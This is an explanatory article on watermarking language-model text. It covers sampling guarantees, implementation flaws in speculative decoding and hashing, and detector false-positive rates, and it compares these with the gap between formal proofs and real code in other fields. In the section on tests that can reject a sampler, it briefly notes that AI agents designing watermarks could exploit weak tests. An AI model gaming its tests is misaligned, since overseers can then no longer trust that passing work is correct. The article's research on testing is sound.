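A large model normally runs once for every token it writes. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single run. If the small model gives a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose p exceeds their q, with probability proportional to the difference. Without a watermark, the result follows the large model's distribution exactly.

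Sander and colleagues give an example in which the small model drafts token A.

| Token | Small model | Large model | Correct replacement | Replacement with reused numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The software always accepts B and C but accepts A only one time in three, so it rejects 40% of all drafts. It replaces the rejected drafts with B or C, which raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.4 and of C from 0.1 to 0.4, matching the large model's probabilities.

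Suppose the software drafts with Gumbel-max and, after rejecting A, runs Gumbel-max again on the replacement probabilities with the same keyed numbers. Those numbers are no longer like fresh ones, because A beat B and C in the first draw. B was three times as likely as C in that draw, so B's loss is stronger evidence of a poor number than C's.

The size of the bias follows from the waiting times. If A's alarm went off at time t, B's number cannot win the second race before time 0.3t/0.25 = 1.2t, while C's can win from 0.1t/0.75, or about 0.13t. C therefore has a head start of about 1.07t. The probability that C fails to win during the head start is e^(−0.8t), which averages 1/1.8 over all possible t. B gets its fair one-in-four chance only after that, so it wins the second race with probability 1/4 × 1/1.8, or about 14%. Across all drafts, B is chosen with probability 0.356 and C with probability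 0.444, whereas the large model gives each 0.4.

This error breaks the per-token guarantee, but it would be hard to see in ordinary text. Sander and colleagues ran a closely related version of it on 480 prompts, using a new key for each answer. They compared −ln p for each chosen token with its expected value, the entropy of the large model's distribution. In the faulty version, −ln p was too high by an average of 0.0117 per token, with a 95% interval from 0.0058 to 0.0178. Their test, which was designed around the theorem, detected a shift that a quality benchmark would probably miss.

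### Correct ways to watermark drafts

The simplest repair is to draw the replacement with a second key, whose numbers are independent of what happened in the draft. TextSeal does this with the two keys it already has. Dathathri and colleagues' fast variant for SynthID-Text also leaves the ordinary acceptance test unchanged, so it keeps the full speed gain. In their test, Gemma 2B drafted three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B to check, and the acceptance rate was very similar with and without the watermark.

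A second key preserves the per-token guarantee but makes detection harder, because the detector can't determine which key produced each token. In Sander and colleagues' tests with eight drafts per round, the last token of each round made up about 37% of the text, and nearly all of these were replacements. With AutoMark's copula, they scored 0.84 on average under the draft key, compared with 1 for unmarked text. A replacement has by definition lost the draft race, so it looks less watermarked than human writing under the draft key.

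Dathathri and colleagues' high-detectability variant keeps the watermark signal but is somewhat slower. The software watermarks both models' distributions with the same key, then compares the results. The output follows the large model's watermarked distribution, which still averages over keys to that model's original distribution. But the two watermarked distributions overlap less than the originals, so the software accepts fewer drafts. In the three-token example with Gumbel-max, it would accept a draft only when both models choose the same token, which lowers the acceptance rate from 60% to 55%.

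Zhengmian Hu and Heng Huang proved in 2024 that no method could keep both speed and watermark strength at their maximum. They counted a watermark as preserved only if every token had exactly the intended watermarked distribution. In *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026), He, Li and colleagues instead measure how strongly each token depends on the keyed numbers. By this measure, a method can keep both at their maximum if the key also decides whether to accept each draft token. Keyed numbers then fully determine the finished token, and the acceptance rate stays the same.

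TextSeal2 reaches a similar result by correcting the reused numbers. Before the second race, it subtracts the progress each alarm made during the first, as ResidualRace does for repeated windows. This removes C's head start, so in the example C wins exactly 75% of the time. The second race also decides how many drafts to keep, so the software needs no separate coin toss for acceptance.

The table shows Sander and colleagues' detection rates for 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, at equal diversity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. All the methods have the per-token guarantee, so they differ only in signal and speed.

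| Watermark | How it treats drafts | Detected, no drafting | Detected, with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Second key | 89% | 50% |
| AutoMark's copula | Second key | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | Second key | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | Second key | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own recipe | Compares watermarked distributions | – | 84%, with 5% fewer tokens per round |
| TextSeal2 | Corrects the reused numbers | 91% | 89% |

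The copula has no drafting mode of its own, so its result comes from a method Meta added for the comparison. With 16 drafts per round, TextSeal2 led OpenAI's recipe by only one point, well within the margin of error.

Drafting also makes it easier to lose the per-response guarantee. With eight drafts, each round uses keyed numbers at up to nine context windows, but the software kept only 2.74 tokens per round on average. The discarded drafts still influenced where the round stopped, so their windows have to count as used. If a programmer recorded only the windows in the finished text, the software could reuse the discarded drafts' numbers later in the response. The sampling rule would still pass the per-token test, but responses would no longer have the same probabilities as under the unwatermarked model.

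### Temperature, top-p and the order of steps

Temperature and top-p don't break the theorem, because the guarantee is relative to the distribution these settings produce. Dathathri and colleagues' method works with any temperature above zero, any top-p threshold above zero, and any top-k that keeps at least two tokens.

Temperature works only if the software applies it before adding the Gumbel noise, however. Gumbel-max adds noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Dividing by the temperature after that changes every sum by the same factor, so the same token is picked and the temperature has no effect. A user who sets it to 0.5 in the weather example expects "overcast" 66% of the time but gets it 50% of the time. The text still matches the model at temperature 1, so a test at that default setting would find nothing wrong. Rialland and colleagues note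 that vLLM's standard sampler already picks tokens with Gumbel noise, so marked and unmarked text can share most of the same code, which should make such a mismatch less likely.

A guarantee that is relative to the settings still lets the provider change them. Raising the default temperature gives the detector more entropy and leaves the watermark just as distortion-free, but users would get different text than before. A fair comparison of a product before and after watermarking therefore has to check that the settings stayed the same.

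Lowering the temperature weakens the signal without affecting the guarantee. In the weather example, halving the temperature reduces the expected gap between the fixed-key distribution and the model's from 0.62 to 0.50. In Sander and colleagues' tests at temperature 0.7, TextSeal2 detected 56% of 200-token answers. At temperature 1, it detected between 71% and 91%, depending on the model.

Anthropic warns of a related problem with six older models: Claude Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Their text "may not reliably carry" the watermark when a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The warning doesn't apply to the newer models. Anthropic doesn't explain the problem, but one possible reason is low entropy, since lowering any of these settings narrows the choice of tokens. The software could also be falling back to its ordinary sampler. Either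 way, the guarantee would still hold and only detection would suffer.

### Random numbers that are too coarse

The proof that Gumbel-max is distortion-free assumes that each token's random number can take any value between 0 and 1. Software has to round these numbers, and how finely it rounds affects rare tokens most, because they are chosen only when their number is extremely close to 1.

The original version of TextSeal rounded too coarsely, as Sander and colleagues report in their paper on its successor. Its hash function could return only 8,191 evenly spaced values, the highest being 8190/8191. By a simple calculation, a single rare token with a probability of one in 1,000 comes up about 6% less often than it should when common tokens hold nearly all the remaining probability. At one in 10,000, it comes up about half as often as it should, and at one in 100,000 almost never.

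This breaks the per-token guarantee, since the shortfall is the same for every key and doesn't average out. The effect on ordinary text was tiny. Sander and colleagues simulated the sampler at 8,059 positions in answers from Qwen3.5-9B, and −ln p for the chosen token averaged 0.001 below its expected value. At the 0.9% of positions with 101 to 1,000 candidate tokens, the error was 0.042. The error would probably be larger in imaginative writing, where many unusual words are candidates, than in factual answers.

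The same hash also made the two keys' numbers slightly correlated, at between −0.01 and −0.02. TextSeal2 adds the keys' values, so the sum varied a little less than the theorem assumes. Scores on watermarked text were 1.2% to 1.6% too low for two of the models. Switching from a generator with 13 bits to one with 53 removed both problems, but some of the published TextSeal2 experiments, including the one on robustness to edits, used the old generator.

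Tournament sampling with scores of 0 or 1 is much less sensitive to rounding because it needs only one fair bit per token and layer, which even a coarse generator can supply. The bits must still be independent across tokens, layers and windows.

Independence depends on the hash function and the length of the seed. TextSeal's original hash multiplies the key and the token numbers by large primes, adds the products and scrambles the digits of the result. It uses a different prime for each position in the window, so reordering the same tokens produces different numbers. The hash is fast but not cryptographic, so independence has to be tested and can't be derived from a standard cryptographic assumption.

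If seeds are too short, different windows can share the same random numbers. A response with 1,000 different windows contains about 500,000 pairs of windows. With 16-bit seeds, seven or eight of those pairs would share a seed by chance. With 32-bit seeds, the chance of any shared seed is about one in 9,000, and with 64-bit seeds it is negligible. Masking doesn't help because it only detects repeated windows, and these windows differ. The per-response guarantee would fail, but the harm would usually be slight because unrelated windows seldom precede the same choice of words.

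Rounding at a single step can also break an otherwise exact algorithm. In TextSeal2's second race, the drafted token has no waiting time left because it already won the first race. In exact arithmetic, its probability of winning again at the same position is zero. If rounding made this probability even slightly positive, the token would win immediately, since zero waiting time beats any other. Sander and colleagues' code therefore explicitly sets the probability to zero.

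## What the detector promises about false accusations

A proof that a watermark is distortion-free covers only the text the model produces. It doesn't show that a detector will find the watermark, that the watermark will survive editing, or that the detector won't flag text people wrote themselves. Each of these claims needs its own proof. In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2024) prove the quality, detection and robustness of their red-green watermark separately.

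Tests from the AutoMark project show how far these properties can diverge. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked answers of 200 to 300 tokens from Qwen3.8-27B, with masking inside each response. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the Gumbel-max watermark in 95% of the unedited English answers, 61% of the answers after another model paraphrased them, and 4% after half the words were randomly deleted. The figures for SynthID-Text were 97%, 68% and 6%.

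The per-token guarantee also doesn't limit false positives. An AI agent in the same project paired Gumbel-max sampling, which has that guarantee, with a detector that combined the usual keyed test with a classifier. The agent had trained the classifier to separate its watermarked texts from human ones, and the classifier learned to recognise AI writing in general. At a supposed false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 31% of unwatermarked chatbot replies.

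### An exact test for Gumbel-max

Each Gumbel-max score is −ln(1 − R), where R is uniform between 0 and 1 in text written without the key. The score exceeds s when R exceeds 1 − e^(−s), which happens with probability e^(−s), so the score has an exponential distribution with mean 1.

Adding n independent scores of this kind gives a total S that follows the Gamma(n, 1) distribution. The p-value of a text with total score s is therefore

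P(S ≥ s) = e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(n−1)/(n−1)!).

For 200 tokens, unmarked text has an average score of 200, and the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is about 234. Watermarked text of the same length would average about 356 if every position offered the same choice as the weather example.

The formula depends only on the number of tokens and their total score, so a provider needs no sample of human writing to set the threshold. People who write in a plain or formulaic style are also no more likely than others to be falsely accused, provided the detector handles repetition correctly. Software that recognises AI writing by its style has neither advantage.

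Some watermark detectors can't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. One is the Bayesian detector that Dathathri and colleagues proposed for SynthID-Text, a classifier that learns from examples to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. Sander and colleagues rejected it for their comparisons because no threshold on its output guarantees such a rate. They also found that it did much worse on kinds of text missing from its training data, but this is weaker evidence because they were testing a competitor's method and could not reproduce Google's results with it.

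### Why early detectors flagged too much text

Early detectors used a z-test, which treats the average score as normally distributed. The Gamma distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution, so a z-test sets the threshold too low. The error is small at a false-positive rate of 1% but grows at stricter settings. For 200 tokens and a target rate of one in a million, the z-test sets the threshold at about 267, which unmarked text passes seven to eight times in a million.

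Repetition causes a much larger error. Counting the same token after the same context window twice breaks the independence that both tests assume. Suppose that 100 of a text's 200 positions contain one repeated pair of window and token, such as the line breaks in a long list. Their shared score counts 100 times, so the total passes the threshold of 234 whenever that score is above about 1.34. This happens for about 26% of keys instead of the intended 1%.

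In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys each. Earlier researchers had checked false positives on only about 500 unmarked texts. The z-tests flagged far more passages than they should have. One passage about a genus of insects, which was largely repeated formatting, received a p-value of 10^(−21) from a red-green detector. Longer context windows reduced the problem, but reliable p-values would have required windows of well over eight tokens, which make a watermark fragile.

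Fernandez and colleagues replaced the z-tests with exact tests, using the Gamma test for Gumbel-max and a binomial test for red-green lists. They also counted each window-token pair only once. The measured false-positive rates then matched the theory, except that they were slightly higher when the watermark used no context window. Dropping every repeated window would also help, but it would discard useful evidence, because a different token after the same window has its own number.

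A detector needs this deduplication even if the generator masks repeated windows, since human writers repeat themselves too. Without it, one watermark can appear easier to detect than another only because its detector flags more text, whether watermarked or not. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) concludes that comparisons which ignore repeated seeds can't be trusted.

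Sander and colleagues ran the Gamma test with deduplication on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the measured false-positive rates followed the nominal rates down to about one in 10,000.

### Correct on average over keys

The derivation of the Gamma test holds the text fixed and treats the random numbers as unknown, so its probabilities are averages over keys, just as in the proofs about text quality. Gloaguen and colleagues call this property soundness over the key. It requires

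P_k[p-value of y under key k ≤ α] ≤ α, for every text y and threshold α.

Once the provider has chosen a key, the detector always gives the same result for a given text. Its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags under that key, and a soundness guarantee over the random choice of key doesn't limit that share.

Gloaguen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a deliberately naive detector. It uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a hundred classes at random, and flags a text if the last token belongs to the first class. Any given text has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being flagged, so the detector is sound over the key at 1%. But for one key in a hundred, the full stop is in the first class, and the detector flags every text that ends in a full stop. Most writers would then fail the test, and repeating it with the same key would not help them.

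Their second criterion, soundness given a key, limits how many keys can behave badly. For every distribution of unmarked texts and every threshold α, it requires

P_k[false-positive rate under key k > α] ≤ β.

With β set to 5%, the criterion still allows some very bad keys. If all texts ended in a full stop, the naive detector would satisfy the criterion, because only 1% of keys would be bad. The detector fails the criterion when the final tokens are more varied. With 50 equally common final tokens, about 40% of keys put at least one of them in the first class, which gives a false-positive rate of 2% or more.

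Any detector that is sound over the key can meet the second criterion by multiplying its p-values by 1/β, which is 20 here. The corrected p-value is then at most 1% only when the original is at most 0.05%. Averaged over keys, at most 0.05% of unmarked texts get an original p-value that low. If more than 5% of keys had a false-positive rate above 1%, those keys alone would push the average above 0.05%, so at most 5% of keys can have a rate that high. The correction raises the naive detector's lowest p-value from 1% to 20%, so it no longer flags anything at the 1% threshold.

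Gloaguen and colleagues tested for the second property with 1,000 keys and 20,000 unmarked texts per key, half of them chatbot replies and half Wikipedia articles in ten languages. TextSeal passed without a correction, while the Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text configurations failed. Instead of the Gamma test, the Gumbel-max detector used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the numbers R are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the SynthID-Text detector used a normal approximation.

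The excess was small. When Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text were each corrected by the smallest multiplier that let them pass, their detection rates after paraphrasing stayed at 41% and 56%, the same as without a correction. The full factor of 20 reduced these rates to 19% and 35%. Of the 52 watermarks designed by AI agents, all but one needed a multiplier of at most 1.08, equivalent to lowering a 1% threshold to about 0.93%. An exact test's false-positive rates average exactly α across keys, so if they vary between keys, some must be above α.

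A simpler safeguard is to measure the false-positive rate under individual keys. *DenMark* (2026) did this for a watermark for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it strictly from left to right. Across 100 keys and two models, the average false-positive rate at a nominal 1% was about 0.6%. The detector's thresholds were cautious enough that even the worst key stayed below 1%, at 0.98%. A provider can run the same check on the key it uses, which gives users more information than a limit on the share of bad keys.

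### Errors that remain however many texts there are

As in the quality tests, the errors of a fixed key largely cancel across varied texts, but not when the texts have a lot in common. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) analyses this problem for a watermark used to estimate what share of a pool of texts came from a model, without identifying individual texts. A keyed hash colours each whole response green or red, and the software slightly favours green responses. An analyst then compares the pool's green share with the share expected in unmarked text.

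The mean squared error of the estimate has two parts. One comes from random sampling and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of texts. The other comes from the bias of the particular key and may not shrink as n grows.

Suppose that unmarked texts are green half the time, averaged over keys, and that the watermark should raise this to 73%. An analyst examines a pool of short, unwatermarked answers in which 60% of the writers gave the same answer and the rest each gave a different one. Under half of all keys, the common answer is green, so the pool is about 80% green and the analyst would conclude that every answer came from the model. Under the other keys, the pool is about 20% green and the analyst would estimate that none did. With more answers from similar writers, the analyst would only measure the misleading share more precisely.

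Variety across the pool removes this bias for unmarked texts, but not always for marked ones. If the model has only one possible response to each prompt, the software can't choose a green one instead. Across many different prompts, about half the responses are green by chance, so the estimate is close to zero even if the model wrote everything. In practice the bias can be modest. It averaged about 0.4 percentage points in pools of 2,000 varied web texts, at the strictest privacy setting that Han and Hashimoto tested, but was noticeably larger with 100 answers to a single programming problem.

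The same mechanism can affect accusations against individuals. Suppose each student in a class hands in a text with 60 scored pairs of window and token, 40 of which come from a question that everyone copied out. The Gamma test's 1% threshold is about 79.5. Under roughly 1.5% of keys, the copied part alone scores 55 or more, compared with an average of 40. The detector then flags at least 16% of the class, though none of them used the model. Averaged over keys, each student's risk of being flagged is still 1%. Removing the shared passage before scoring would solve the problem, but a detector that scores one text at a time can't identify which part is shared.

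### Why low entropy limits detection

Predictable text carries little watermark signal, and a distortion-free watermark can't strengthen it by giving green tokens a bigger bonus, as a red-green watermark can. *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) concludes that the distortion-free property protects quality but inherently limits detectability.

For Gumbel-max, Sander and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected score of n watermarked tokens:

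E[S] ≥ n + (π²/6 − 1) × H,

where H is the total entropy of the text, measured with natural logarithms. The factor π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645. Since the score of unmarked text varies by about √n, the signal has to grow faster than √n to stand out. With an entropy of 0.5 per token, the bound implies that about 52 tokens are enough to catch half of all watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. With an entropy of 0.1, it takes about 1,300. One fifth of the entropy can therefore require 25 times as much text.

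A detector can recover some of this loss by giving more weight to tokens that had plausible alternatives. Sander and colleagues estimate the entropy at each position with a second language model. In their tests, using a compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters lowered the median p-value from about 10^(−4.8) to 10^(−6.2), and using the original 27-billion-parameter model lowered it to 10^(−8.2). The weighted score no longer follows an exact Gamma distribution, so they fit an approximate one, which gave conservative results on the million Wikipedia passages.

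Unmarked text around a marked passage also hides the signal. When Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens inside longer Wikipedia texts, a test of the whole document no longer detected the watermark at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Testing smaller sections still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens. The detector has to correct for the number of sections it tests, as it does when it tests multiple keys.

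### What a flag says about one writer

When a detector misses more watermarked text, its flags become less reliable, even if its false-positive rate is exactly right. Suppose an examiner checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 carry the watermark, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the detector catches 80% of the marked essays, it flags 400 of them and 95 unmarked ones, so about 19% of the flagged students are innocent. If the essays are so predictable that the detector catches only 20% of the marked ones, it flags 100 of them and the same 95 unmarked ones, so almost half of the flagged students are innocent. A p-value of 1% therefore doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the writer is guilty.

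A correct detection can also mislead. The Gamma test assumes that the text has no connection with the key, but a student who quotes and fully credits a chatbot's answer puts a real watermark into the essay. Gloaguen and colleagues advise against using a watermark as the only evidence in high-stakes decisions.

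## How far to trust proven properties of AI safety tools

Gumbel-max sampling provably leaves every token's probability unchanged on average over keys. That doesn't prove that the watermark has no effect on the answers users get, but providers' public statements tend to sound more like this second claim. According to an Anthropic support page that Daring Fireball quotes, the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability of Claude's response". Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes a signal in the text "without affecting the quality of its outputs". The per-response guarantee supports both statements for a single answer, on average over keys, but not for a user who asks the same question ten times.

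It is easy to overlook that such guarantees are averages over keys. Suppose a provider draws each response's key from a pool of 64 and uses plain Gumbel-max. After a given context window, a word with a probability of 0.5 should be chosen under 32 of the keys, but in a pool this small the number is typically off by four. Users then get the word about 56% or 44% of the time. More traffic doesn't correct this, because the pool stays the same. The theorem still holds because it averages over all possible pools, and their errors cancel out.

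The proof also needs random numbers that real software can only approximate. *CertMark* (2026), which uses Gumbel-max sampling to hide a short message in the text, states that the numbers must be uniform and independent given the text so far, and that they must be fresh at every step. TextSeal's coarse hash function broke the first condition. A repeated window breaks the second, so *CertMark* then switches to numbers tied to the token's position instead of turning the watermark off.

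The hash was a programming flaw, and a better generator fixed it. Debugging can't prevent identical answers to repeated prompts, because software that follows the published algorithm exactly will produce them. In that case, the code is right and the public claim is too broad. The best-documented failures of formal guarantees in other fields are mostly programming flaws.

### Privacy guarantees that failed in code

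Differential privacy limits how much a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model, can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the randomized method that produces the result. The guarantee with parameter ε is

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S], for every set of results S.

A small ε means that an observer learns little about whether the dataset includes that person. For a simple statistic, the usual method is to add random noise, often from the Laplace distribution.

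Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the textbook way of generating this noise doesn't provide the guarantee on a real computer. Floating-point random numbers take only finitely many values, so the noisy result can equal some numbers but not others, and which ones are possible depends on the true answer. If a result is possible with D but impossible with D′, an observer who sees it can rule out D′. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so no ε is large enough to satisfy it.

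TextSeal's coarse hash similarly made some rare tokens almost impossible, but the harm was far smaller because the two guarantees use different measures of error. Differential privacy limits a ratio of probabilities, and a single impossible result makes it infinite. The natural measure for a watermark is a difference in probabilities, so losing a token with a probability of one in 100,000 changes the distribution by only that amount.

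In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found a failure experimentally when they audited the open-source code for backpropagation clipping, a new way to train models privately that outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30. An audit can test how well an attacker distinguishes models trained with a particular example from models trained without it. If the guarantee holds, an attacker who wrongly answers "included" for 1% of the models trained without the example can correctly answer "included" for at most e^ε × 1% of the models trained with it, which is about 1.2% when ε is 0.2. An attacker who reached 5% would show that ε is at least ln 5, or about 1.6.

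The lower bound on ε measured in the audit exceeded the claimed upper bound, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not satisfy its guarantee. They say that errors in implementations and proofs of differential privacy are surprisingly common and sometimes very hard to detect.

Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one, because an audit gives only a lower bound on the leak. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) discusses an audit that needs only one training run, and for some algorithms its bound seems to stay below the true value. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), tests that look only at inputs and outputs also struggle with modern software, which chains many components. The paper proposes examining the steps in between. Watermarked chatbots also chain many components. Sander and colleagues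 found the error in speculative decoding by comparing the chosen tokens with the large model's probabilities, which an outsider who has only the finished text can't do.

Differential privacy has two advantages over the watermark guarantee. Its probabilities are over noise that the software draws afresh for each release, so they describe what happens in deployment. It also has a rule for repeated use: k releases with parameter ε have a combined parameter of at most kε. The watermark guarantee covers each response separately and has no such rule. The nearest equivalent would be for providers to publish κ, the probability that two responses with matching windows get the same random numbers.

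### Robustness certificates and rounding errors

A change too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Robustness certifiers try to prove that no change up to a certain size will change the answer. One method computes a bound K on how fast the gap between the top two classes' scores can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is m, no change smaller than m/K can alter the answer.

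*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network for which an earlier certifier gives a false guarantee. The network takes one input x and outputs the scores wx and −wx, where w is a few trillionths, so it picks the first class for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. Rounding errors made the earlier certifier compute a K of 0. This made m/K, the size of change it certifies as safe, infinite for every input except zero, although moving from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the answer. The formally verified certifier computed a K of about 7.3 × 10^(−12). For an input of 0.001, this certifies changes of up to about 0.001, which is the true distance to the boundary between the classes.

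Neural network verifiers typically reason about exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the network run on floating-point arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed adversarial images that exploit this difference, and concluded that a verifier that ignores it provides no safety guarantee against malicious inputs. They propose modeling the arithmetic of both programs correctly, or using quantized networks, which avoid the problem.

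Rounding matters more here than in watermark quality because an attacker can search for a single input where rounding changes the answer. Nobody chooses prompts to make a chatbot's rare words slightly rarer, so the average error is a fair measure of the harm to quality. Watermark detectors do face attackers, such as people who want to forge a watermark, so small errors in detection deserve more attention.

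A robustness certificate applies to the particular network in use, whereas the watermark theorem holds only on average over the keys the provider could have chosen. No detectable watermark can be guaranteed distortion-free for the key the provider actually uses.

### What Mistral's Lean proofs cover

Keyrings gives each request a secret set of keys from a pool, and Mistral describes its guarantees as "machine-checked in Lean 4 + Mathlib". Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step, and Mathlib is its main library of established mathematics. A proof that passes is correct, but readers still need to check which statement it proves.

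Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how someone might misstate Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, as the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, which would at least reveal the mistake. A mismatch is harder to notice when the Lean statement is true but narrower than the advertised one, because it can be proved. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

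Mistral's announcement makes two claims that a theorem could establish. The first is the per-token guarantee that each token "exactly" follows the model's next-token distribution, and the second is that the detector's p-values are conservative. Mistral relies on measured Self-BLEU for diversity across repeated prompts, so "machine-checked" shouldn't be read as a proof of the multi-response guarantee, which a pool of reusable keyrings can't provide anyway.

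"Exactly" also assumes that the keyed numbers are truly random. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents software for checking statistics papers in Lean, with a label that suits such results. The software marks a result "verified conditionally" when its proof depends on unproved inputs, and names each one. When Wang gave the same papers directly to a language model with Lean, some of the statements reported as proved were narrower than the papers' own.

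The announcement refers to "the method's guarantees", so the proofs probably cover the mathematics of the sampler and detector, not the program on Mistral's servers. If so, they can't rule out a coarse random number generator, a temperature setting applied too late, or a missing record of discarded drafts. A customer who wants assurance against these flaws can check the Lean files for a theorem about the serving code.

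Such theorems are possible. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's encryption library, working from its compiled machine code. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the properties and the processor's behaviour.

Even this result covers only a compiled test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side-channel attacks and key generation among the exclusions. A watermark proof that left out the choice of keys would omit the step that most affects repeated answers.

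Software labeled "verified" can also contain an unproved step. Symbolic Software (2026), one side in a dispute over a verified cryptography library, reports that the library's formal specification contained a wrong formula while the code had the right one. A proof that the two agree should have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had told the proof checker to assume that part, and a status file still listed it as verified. The Ethereum Foundation describes newly found gaps in the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. One remedy is a tool, presented in slides by the physicist Max Tegmark, that lists every assumption behind a "verified" label and classifies the reason for each.

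### Tests that can reject a sampler

AutoMark, the project in which AI agents design watermarks, runs statistical tests on the code itself. Gloaguen and colleagues needed strict tests because an agent can exploit a weak one. To check for distortion, their software watermarks each of a set of next-token distributions under many random keys and averages the results. It rejects the scheme if the average differs significantly from the original distribution. The test looks for a shift in any single token's probability and for small shifts spread over many tokens. To detect the small shifts, it finds a suspicious pattern in one sample and tests it on another, so that chance patterns don't count against the scheme.

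This method tests the code that actually runs, so it can catch errors that a proof about the algorithm would miss. But detecting small errors takes many keys. If a token should have a probability of one in 10,000 but comes up half as often, as with TextSeal's old hash, the shortfall under Gumbel-max would reach three standard errors only after about 360,000 keys. If a hundred such tokens are affected, testing them together takes only about 3,600 keys, because their combined probability drops from 1% to 0.5%.

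Testing with more keys can't reveal shared randomness, because the distortion test averages over keys and checks only the per-token guarantee. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated windows violate distortion-freeness across a larger body of text, so they measure quality and diversity separately. Plain Gumbel-max and RotationFirst, which one of the agents designed, both have the property that the test checks. But in the final comparison, with English prompts and Llama-3.1-8B, plain Gumbel-max moved one version of Self-BLEU 20% away from the unwatermarked level, while RotationFirst moved it by 2.1%.

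A test for pairs of responses would be easy to add. For each key, the software could draw twice from the same window, with two equally likely tokens, and count how often the draws agree. Twenty keys would be enough to tell Gumbel-max from independent sampling. As a pass-or-fail condition, however, the test would reject every detectable watermark that reuses seeds, by Wu and colleagues' impossibility theorem. It would be more useful if it reported how much more often the draws agree than independent draws would, so that a regulator or customer could set a limit.

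Customers can sometimes measure this. In Mistral's API, marking is off by default and a parameter turns it on for each request, so a customer can send the same prompt 100 times with the mark and 100 times without it. If the opening sentence contains ten choices between two equally likely words, about 5 of the 4,950 pairs of unmarked answers should open identically. With a pool of 64 plain Gumbel-max keys, about 82 pairs of marked answers should.

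Mistral also has a public detection page, which outsiders can use to test for false positives with the keys Mistral actually uses. If they submitted about 3,000 varied, unmarked texts and none were flagged, they could say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. Both experiments depend on Mistral allowing that many queries, but neither requires access to the keys.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

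Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems themselves, not only for the tools around them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. Such a proof is attractive because it covers every situation the model includes, while testers can try only some.

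Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a formal proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model accurately enough. A proof also often holds only for one configuration, and operators change configurations. For example, SynthID-Text's non-distortion theorem no longer applies if an operator changes one number, the candidates per match, from two to three.

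More recent advocates of formal methods accept much of this. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that proving a program matches its specification rules out one kind of attack, but still leaves attacks through side channels and through differences between the specification and the world. The post therefore treats proof as one layer of defence among several.

Supporters can also start with narrower properties. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* describes a prototype in which a language model writes code along with proofs that every dangerous function call is safe. A tool generates the conditions to prove, so the user doesn't have to write formal logic. The prototype rules out one common weakness, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside its intended folder. The Signal proof weakens the objection that formal verification is too expensive for real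 software.

Text watermarks are close to the best case for a formal guarantee. The property can be stated in one line, the sampler is a small program, and the proof doesn't require a model of human behaviour. Yet the usual specification doesn't cover what users get when they repeat a prompt, which matters to them. This supports critics of formal safety guarantees, since specifying harmless behaviour for a general AI system would be far harder.

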